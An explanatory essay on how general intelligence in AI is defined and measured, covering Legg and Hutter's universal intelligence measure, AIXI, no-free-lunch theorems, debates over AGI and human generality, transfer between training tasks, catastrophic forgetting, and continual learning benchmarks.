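Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They settled on this after surveying some 70 definitions, according to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The formula turns each part of the phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

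- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number, and collecting it is the agent's goal, so every environment comes with its own task.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
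- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward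 whatever the agent does.

The score strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner, which records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, repeats the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner fails at a game that rewards only alternating between two moves, because it doesn't record its own last move. An agent that remembers its last move can win that game. One that also looks two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, where going up brings no reward and sliding down brings a large one. Each addition generally raises the score.

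### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

The weights depend on the reference machine. Suppose there were only three environments, with made-up rewards and unrealistically short programs:

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Program length and weight on machine A | Program length and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a signal | 0 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
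| Finding the way out of a maze | 0 | 0.6 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Chess | 1 | 0.2 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine A, the generalist scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.28, and the specialist scores 1/32, or about 0.03. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, so its program for chess is very short, but its programs for the other tasks are each two bits longer than on machine A. On machine B, the same generalist scores about 0.17 and the same specialist scores 0.50.

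Switching reference machines can change the weights only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by running a translator program, so the switch adds at most the translator's length to K. But even a 20-bit translator lets a weight change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the machines were simple.

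Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, there is a reference machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even an agent that does nothing can be rated nearly the most intelligent. The machines in the proof are contrived. One could exclude them by allowing only machines with a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but someone would then have to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to identify a natural one mathematically and did not succeed.

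### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

One can read Υ as the reward an agent should expect if its environment is chosen at random, with the weights as the odds. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest Υ. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis with weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the weight of the rest. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under each hypothesis, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest average.

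AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and the questioner then shoots them. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, note that a specialised algorithm may also do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set of tasks widens towards all computable ones, provided both have learned from the same data.

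No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Even if K were known, weighing every possible future under every hypothesis would take far too much computation.

AIXI therefore sets an upper limit but provides no way to build anything. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because a large enough table could list what AIXI would do in every situation during its first *k* steps, and later rewards matter less and less. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to fill it in. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics isn't immediately enough to build a modern engine.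 Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computation, but the brute-force ones need rapidly growing amounts of it to keep improving steadily.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited but feasible version of how AIXI predicts, and that software for search and planning could be added to the model. They leave open how closely real agents follow this design.

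An earlier approach, also based on Kolmogorov complexity (K), did lead to a usable test. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, replaces K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Its questions are letter series graded by complexity. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-Test for testing only prediction, whereas an agent in the world also has to act.

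AIXI itself can go wrong when it acts. Researchers once conjectured that it would end up behaving optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this fails for some choices of weights. In Leike and Hutter's example, the starting weights make AIXI almost certain that departing from a fixed routine will end all reward forever. It then keeps to the routine as long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, so it never finds out that this belief is false. If the routine predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. More experience doesn't fix this, because AIXI's own choices determine what it experiences.

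### No free lunch

A theorem David Wolpert proved in 1996 seems to rule out general learning. It concerns a learner that sees the correct yes-or-no answers for some of a finite set of inputs and has to guess the rest. Every learner's accuracy on the unseen inputs is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible assignments of answers, with each assignment weighted equally. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems.

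This follows from counting the possibilities. Suppose there are ten inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the learner has seen seven of the answers. The other three are still open, so eight assignments of answers fit what it has seen. For any one of the unseen inputs, the answer is yes in four of the eight and no in the other four, so any guess is right in exactly half of them. A related theorem is that every learner does badly at some task that another learner does perfectly.

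The theorem holds only if all assignments count equally, and almost all of them have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quantify this using the same measure K. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string. If the world were a fair sample of these possibilities, past observations would not help predict the future, and people could not learn anything either.

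Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the labels in various tables of data and in two standard collections of small photographs. A network that predicts well can compress the labels, because those it correctly rates as likely take few bits to record. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the raw labels. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of non-visual data, such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, as images. Networks designed for vision could still learn from them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share a good deal of structure, and that one learner with a preference for simple patterns can exploit it across many fields.

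So the theorem does not rule out general AI, which only has to handle the tasks people face in a structured world. Legg and Hutter give the same answer to critics who cite the theorem against their measure, which does not weight all tasks equally. However, the experiments do not show that one system will be the best at every task. They used datasets that people had already found worth collecting, which makes shared structure more likely, and a specialist system with the same preference for simplicity could still do better in its own field.

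### Whether general AI means anything without a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the choice of tasks into the definition. On this account an agent is never simply an AGI. It is an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that says how likely each task is, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computation, time and data. It then has to meet nine conditions, among them breadth, robustness, the ability to use tools and well-judged confidence in its own success. The condition for breadth reads:

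P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from the distribution

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the agent may fail. If δ is 0.05, the agent has to pass at least 95% of the tasks.

Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify these things, and calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error. The definition is useful because it requires the details that "most cognitive tasks" leaves out, but Majumdar's conclusions go further than the theorems support.

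One theorem states that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The proof is valid, but a single task barely tests generality, so it doesn't show that two sensible samples of office work, for example, would lead to different conclusions about whether an agent is an AGI.

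Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make an agent lose its status, but the theorem requires a change larger than δ. If δ is 5% and the agent has so far failed no tasks, more than 5% of the probability has to move to tasks it fails. An agent that already fails 4.9% of the time would lose its status after a shift of about 0.1%, but a candidate who barely passed an exam could likewise have failed with slightly different questions.

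Another result is that an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions of tasks equals its score on its worst task. This is true because one of those distributions contains only the worst task. But an agent that scored 0.9 on its worst task would score at least 0.9 under every distribution. The theorem shows how demanding a claim about all distributions is, but leaves open whether some agent could meet it on a finite list of tasks. The proof that no agent can be robust to every kind of disturbance has a gap, since it works only if no failures are tolerated. If failures on up to 5% of tasks are tolerated, an agent still counts as robust to a disturbance that spoils 1% of them.

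The last major result is that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI when given its description. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do for all programs. The result rules out a test that is always right about every agent, but testers can still gather good evidence about a particular agent. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that their own programs will stop, although no program can determine this for every program. If the list of tasks is finite and the time limit is fixed, a tester can also run the agent on each task.

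Any measure of general intelligence still depends on a choice of distribution over tasks. This applies to Legg and Hutter's measure too, because its weights are such a distribution. But a forecaster can address this by specifying the tasks. For example, a prediction that by a certain year AI will do 95% of the tasks in today's office jobs, within a stated budget and to a stated standard, is meaningful, though it may be wrong.

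### Whether people are general

Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score particularly well on their measure, because much of the human brain is devoted to processing sensory information, which makes it "quite specialised". They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people, but they had no experiments to settle the question.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. One co-author is Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of neural networks. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive the abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet it is not particularly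 hard to write a program that beats him. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Bats and some other animals can also navigate by echo, which people can't do well.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already rejected the claim in a post on X in December 2025. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. As Goldfeder and colleagues report Hassabis's argument, a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is a claim about what a brain can learn in principle, so humans' weakness at chess compared with machines does not refute it.

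Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains have this property, and that it would matter little if they did. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides' arguments have a weak point. Many machines can carry out any computation in principle, including an old home computer if one ignores its limited memory. This shows that a machine can follow any program, but the dispute is about learning, which requires discovering the right program from experience. The "tiny sliver" argument also proves little, because most of the possible problems outside the sliver are the patternless ones of the no-free-lunch theorem, which nothing can learn. The chess example concerns skill at one task rather than the range of tasks someone can learn. Carlsen can lose to a chess program and still be able to learn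 to drive, speak Spanish and run a company, none of which the program can do.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general". People are not universal in Legg and Hutter's sense, and Hassabis didn't say they were. But people can learn an unusually wide range of the tasks that matter to them, and most definitions of AGI use this range as their standard. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling a standard based on people "general", but the name doesn't affect how capable a system that met it would be.

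Their practical argument for specialisation is more substantial. They write that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, because unrelated tasks compete for the same limited capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. These last two points are weak objections to a system that gives most of its effort to a few kinds of task, or that learns things useful for many tasks at once. They accept that a general system could succeed by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, but they count this as specialisation. That makes their claim hard to refute, since almost any successful general system could be described this way.

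Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the field's goal. An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. It would not need to have all these skills at once. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills, which is close to François Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns. They favour systems that learn a predictive model of the world, but their definition does not require any particular design.

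SAI has the advantage of testing learning directly, so nobody has to keep extending a list of skills. But it is a strange goal for people who reject generality, because a system that can learn to beat humans at everything they do needs enormous breadth. It also still requires choosing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, and learning speed can be measured in hours, examples or energy. One system might learn languages in a day and laboratory work in a year, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone would again have to decide how much each task counts.

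## How learning carries over to new tasks, and why it often does not last

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. Without it, a general system would need training on every task, and someone would have to think of all the tasks in advance, so most hopes for general AI depend on transfer. But learning one task can also worsen performance in another, and the benefits of transfer can disappear because training a model on something new often damages what it learned before.

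### Why a classifier stays narrow

Take a model that sorts photographs of skin into "harmless" and "cancerous". Such a model is a classifier, and engineers train it on photographs that doctors have already labelled. The penalty has the same form as in next-token prediction, with *p* now the probability that the model gave to the doctor's label. The training objective is the average over all N photographs:

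L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Suppose a small change to the weights would help the model tell cats from dogs but leave its answers about skin unchanged. L would stay the same, so training would neither favour the change nor preserve it if it happened by chance. The model couldn't use the ability anyway, because it only outputs the probabilities of two labels.

The classifier may still happen to learn something useful for other tasks. A neural network computes in layers, each using the numbers produced by the one before. In image networks, early layers typically detect edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into textures and shapes. Engineers call the numbers these layers produce a representation of the image. Cats and dogs have edges too, so an engineer can replace the last layer with a new one for animals and reuse the rest. How well this works depends partly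 on luck. If doctors tend to lay a ruler next to suspicious moles, detecting rulers lowers L but does not help the network recognise cats.

### Ways of making a system broader

In multi-task training, engineers deliberately make tasks share representations by training one network on several tasks at once and minimising the sum of the penalties. When two tasks share a weight, both contribute to its update, so transfer can be helpful or harmful. If task A requires an increase of 0.3 and task B an increase of 0.2, the weight rises by 0.5 and performance on both tasks improves. If task B instead requires a decrease of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.2 and performance on task A gets worse.

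Someone still has to choose the tasks and collect labels for each. Pretraining avoids most of this work by using an objective whose examples take little human effort to produce, such as next-token prediction, where the text itself contains the right answer. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already capture a good deal about language or images, so it usually needs far fewer examples than training from random weights. *RoboCat* (2023), for instance, describes a robot controller that was trained on 240 tasks and then learned 13 more from 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations each.

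With a large language model, a user can often skip fine-tuning and put a few examples in the prompt. A model that receives "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:" will probably continue with "pain". This is in-context learning, which researchers demonstrated on a broad range of tasks in 2020, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). The examples affect the output because the model predicts each token from everything in its context, the text it can take in at once. Pretraining plausibly produces this ability because documents are full of glossaries, tables and other patterns, and a model that picks up a pattern after a few entries predicts the rest better. Since in-context learning changes no weights, its effect ends when the examples leave the context.

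Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In a common version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to one problem and a program scores them. Each answer then becomes more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight answers are right (score 1) and six are wrong (score 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on varied problems should strengthen habits that help with many of them, such as checking a result before answering. But the method can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

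### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer from task A to task B, researchers train one copy of a model on A and then B, train another copy on B alone, and test both on B:

transfer = score on B with training on A − score on B without it

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They used GRPO on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

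| Subject tested | Trained on this subject only | Trained on the other subject, then this one | Trained on this subject, then the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (other subject: mathematics) | 38.3 | 40.8 | 25.4 |
| Mathematics (other subject: science) | 82.8 | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| Logic (other subject: science) | 88.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |

Transfer from mathematics to science was positive (40.8 − 38.3 = +2.5 points), but transfer from science to mathematics was negative (77.8 − 82.8 = −5.0 points). The 2.5-point gain could be chance, since the science test has only a few hundred questions. Chance is much harder to accept as the reason the science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 when the model learned mathematics after science, which shows it losing a skill it had already learned.

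With three subjects, the order mattered even more. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 69%, while the reverse order gave 56%. Mixing the three subjects gave 72%, although the mathematics score was higher with the first sequence than with the mixture.

Many experiments use a simpler comparison, training a model only on task A and checking whether its score on task B changes. This shows whether training on A is enough to improve performance on B, but not whether it makes B easier to learn.

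### Gato, an early generalist

DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early test of how wide a range of tasks one network could perform. It used a single set of weights to caption pictures, hold simple conversations, play Atari games and control a robot arm, among hundreds of other tasks.

Its developers left four tasks out of the training data to test whether this breadth helped with new ones. They fine-tuned four versions of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had pretrained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks of the same kind, one only on images and text, and one had no pretraining. Pretraining on everything worked best for swinging up a pole and for a simulated assembly task. For gathering apples in a simulated 3D world, it was no better than pretraining on similar tasks. In the Atari game Boxing, the version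 without pretraining did best, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the other data.

The clearest success was on a real robot. In all of Gato's robot data, the arm stacked a red object on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a system trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's fine-tuning also included simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may account for some of the gap.

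Gato was worse at Atari games than a specialist network of the same size. The developers trained the specialist only on 51 Atari games, and it beat the average person at 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. This fits the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that unrelated tasks compete for limited capacity. However, the developers had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.

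*Kinetix* (2024) had similarly mixed results on simulated physics tasks. Fine-tuning a broadly trained agent usually beat training a new one from scratch, but on one level the broadly trained agent learned more slowly.

### Whether training in mathematics helps with anything else

Developers like to train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that many had not improved at other tasks. The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions from a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement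 learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

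The model learned mathematics with both methods, but imitation badly damaged skills that need little reasoning. Its score on the test of following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after imitation and rose slightly to 70.0 after reinforcement learning. This is probably because imitation pushes the model token by token towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model itself produces. Huan and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed them much less than imitation had.

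They also propose a transferability index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score. They average these gains over a group of tests and compare the result with mathematics:

index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics

For the tests that need little reasoning, the index is +29 after reinforcement learning and −41 after imitation. The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead because even a modest rise from a low score is a large relative gain. The model trained by reinforcement learning rose from 10.0 to 28.2 on one conversation test, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of its gain in this group. Without that test, its index would be about 5. A second imitation model, trained on solutions written without extended reasoning, kept a higher average on these tests (29.0) but has an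 index of −250 because its gain in mathematics was so small.

Reinforcement learning on one task can also make a model much worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and the model's coding score fell from 67.5 to 29.6. Training on more conventional mathematics problems lowered the coding score less, to 60.6, and raised the score on logic puzzles from 9.1 to 24.1. But when they started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, training on CountDown lowered the coding score only from 72.9 to 70.5.

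This difference suggests that such experiments partly measure the form of the answer. A model that can program but presents its code in the wrong format gets no marks. Li and colleagues found that after they trained the base model on code, it answered other kinds of question in inconsistent formats, which kept the scoring software from finding the answers. A change in format can also raise scores. On one puzzle test, mathematics training raised the base model's score from 0.3 to 21.5, but the version that could follow instructions scored 31.5 before any of this training and slightly less after mathematics training.

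Positive transfer can also come from skills the model learned in pretraining. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained their small model on one subject at a time and tested it on mathematics. Training on mathematics raised the score by 25.7 points, and training on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth raised it by 24.2. The puzzles taught no mathematics, so they probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. Training on the puzzles raised the model's score on them from 21% to 98%, while training on any other subject raised it only to between 26% and 33%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of mathematics but few puzzles of this kind.

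*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a learned model scoring the answers, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The reverse did not hold. Models needed the learned scorer to improve at open-ended tasks, and checking answers against a fixed solution soon stopped helping. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra but remained poor at the games. This is much easier to explain as the model getting better at using what it already knew than as a skill carried over from the games.

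Mathematics training improves other abilities in some models, especially when it uses reinforcement learning. These experiments have not established how much of the improvement is new skill rather than knowledge the model already had from pretraining. The difference hardly matters to someone who just wants a better model, but it matters a great deal for general AI, because old knowledge will not be enough for tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data.

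### Whether code teaches reasoning

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports earlier findings that training on computer code improves reasoning, even on tasks unrelated to programming. The idea is attractive because a program spells out a procedure step by step.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how pure code affects mathematical ability by pretraining models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. They defined pure code as programs without comments or explanations, and separated it from documents that mix code with ordinary language. For comparison, they trained models without the pure code, adding more of the other data to keep the total amount of training the same. The models trained with pure code were better at programming, as expected, but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. They scored 22.64% lower on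 MATH, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on easier school problems.

The models trained without pure code saw more mathematics, because mathematical texts replaced part of the code. The experiment therefore shows that pure code helped the models learn mathematics less than the same amount of replacement data did, not that code damages mathematical ability. It is still evidence against the stronger claim that training on pure code improves reasoning in general.

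Zhao and colleagues think the earlier gains came partly from documents that combine code with explanation. One earlier study had counted web pages and other formatted text as code. To test the idea further, Zhao's team replaced part of the mathematics data with texts whose reasoning was clearly structured, without changing the total amount of mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56% and programming scores fell by about 1%, but results on the easier school problems became somewhat worse.

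Zhao and colleagues found that code, which contains little about ordinary physical events, also lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense by a little over 2%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) links a larger share of code to worse results on the same two tests and better results on a test of social reasoning. Those are correlations among small models trained on mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code, so they are suggestive at best.

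### Why new training overwrites old skills

The fall in science scores after mathematics training is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training sharply reduces an earlier ability. A toy model with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this happens. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 2, so the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 3. Because the second input is zero, only w₁ affects the answer, and training on B changes the weights to (3, 1). The model now gets B right but answers 4 instead of 2 on task A.

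The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) solve A and B. Training on B alone did not lead to these weights because the penalty for B has no term for A. The same thing happens on a much larger scale in a large network, where each weight contributes to many abilities.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, group the classic remedies into four families, and the toy model shows how they differ:

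- **Replay** mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. With both tasks in the data, the toy model ends up at (3, −1).
- **Gradient-based methods** allow only changes that interfere little with earlier tasks. Here that means raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount, which also leads to (3, −1).
- **Regularisation** adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before. In the toy model both weights mattered equally. If the penalty for a change is as strong as the penalty for an error, training stops at (2, 1), which gives 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so both are wrong.
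- **Architecture-based methods** reserve separate weights for each task or add new ones. The old weights stay safe, but the tasks share less and the network may have to grow.

The regularisation example illustrates the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Protecting a model's old knowledge more strongly reduces forgetting but makes it harder for the model to learn new tasks.

Large language models also forget. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension during successive rounds of fine-tuning, and larger models lost more. In other experiments, training on new tasks weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. Some of this loss is less serious than it looks, because the knowledge can still be in the model even though the model has stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the lower layers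 during training largely prevents this kind of loss.

*Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, goes too far in saying that catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny ones of 35 years ago. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned large new collections of text with almost no loss, thanks to a small amount of replay and a suitable schedule for the size of the updates. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though the cure he has in mind is his own algorithm.

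A laboratory that has kept its old data can therefore update a model in occasional large batches. Learning continuously from use is harder. One set of weights usually serves many customers, so a mistake or private detail learned from one customer could affect the others. Every change to the weights could also undo earlier safety training, so the developer would have to keep retesting the model. Most developers freeze the weights before release and put what they have learned into the next version.

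### Contexts, notes and retrieval

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills after the main training while keeping the useful old ones. *Continual Learning Exam* describes it with one formula that covers changes inside and outside the model:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them, and e is new experience. U is the update rule, and θ′ and s′ are the weights and the store after the update. If the weights are frozen, θ′ = θ and all the learning has to go into s.

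The simplest store is the context. The harness leaves the whole record of earlier work in place, and the model learns from it as it would from examples in a prompt. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. When the record gets too long, the harness can replace older parts with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The model can also write notes to a file and read them later. In retrieval, software searches a store of notes or documents for passages related to the current task and puts only those into the context.

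Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much such methods help. They ran each system on a series of related problems, once with its earlier experience and once without, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has gained 20 of the 80 points it could have gained, or 25%. One series has 40 questions about a database with strange table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that stores these details needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so the system also has to detect that some of its stored information is out of date.

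Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full record in its context, compared with 18.2% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory tools, but this depends on the tool. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a retrieval system called Mem0 and 20.1% with plain context. Models often failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

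Those models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones make better use of notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game with 21 objectives. The model plays ten games, taking notes, and Epoch AI compares the better of the last two with the better of two games played without practice. In July 2026, practice made no difference or even lowered the results. By October, it added two to three objectives for several leading models, and five for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting. An outside auditor thought the set-up might understate what models can learn, partly because of how it handles notes and summaries.

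More context did not always help in this game, so the length of text a model can accept is a poor guide to how much of it the model can use. In August, Epoch AI compared summarising the context at 250,000 tokens with waiting until it was about 90% full, which for most models meant around 900,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier summaries, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

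*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) applied the comparison to AI agents doing machine-learning research. Each of five agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from task to task, and another started each task without them. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with a history led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead of their fresh copies. The history mostly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner. It sometimes hurt later, when agents stuck with a method that had worked on an earlier task.

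Memory might help more over longer sequences, since half an hour is a short time and Qin and colleagues also found larger benefits on later tasks in some series. But an agent that only reaches the same result faster has learned something less valuable than one that reaches a better result.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers professional work such as finance, engineering and healthcare. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the system learned from earlier levels, because a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the tasks. Later levels may also be harder, in which case a steady pass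 rate would hide some learning. A comparison with a system that forgets everything between levels would show whether learning had helped.

### Whether external memory is enough

Some researchers regard continual learning as the main ability that today's models lack. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving the company, objects that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after a failure. Tworek would not call a system AGI until it could work its way out of difficulties.

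Others expect existing methods to solve the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares external memory to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. A machine may not need to learn as people do if a large context and good retrieval achieve the same result.

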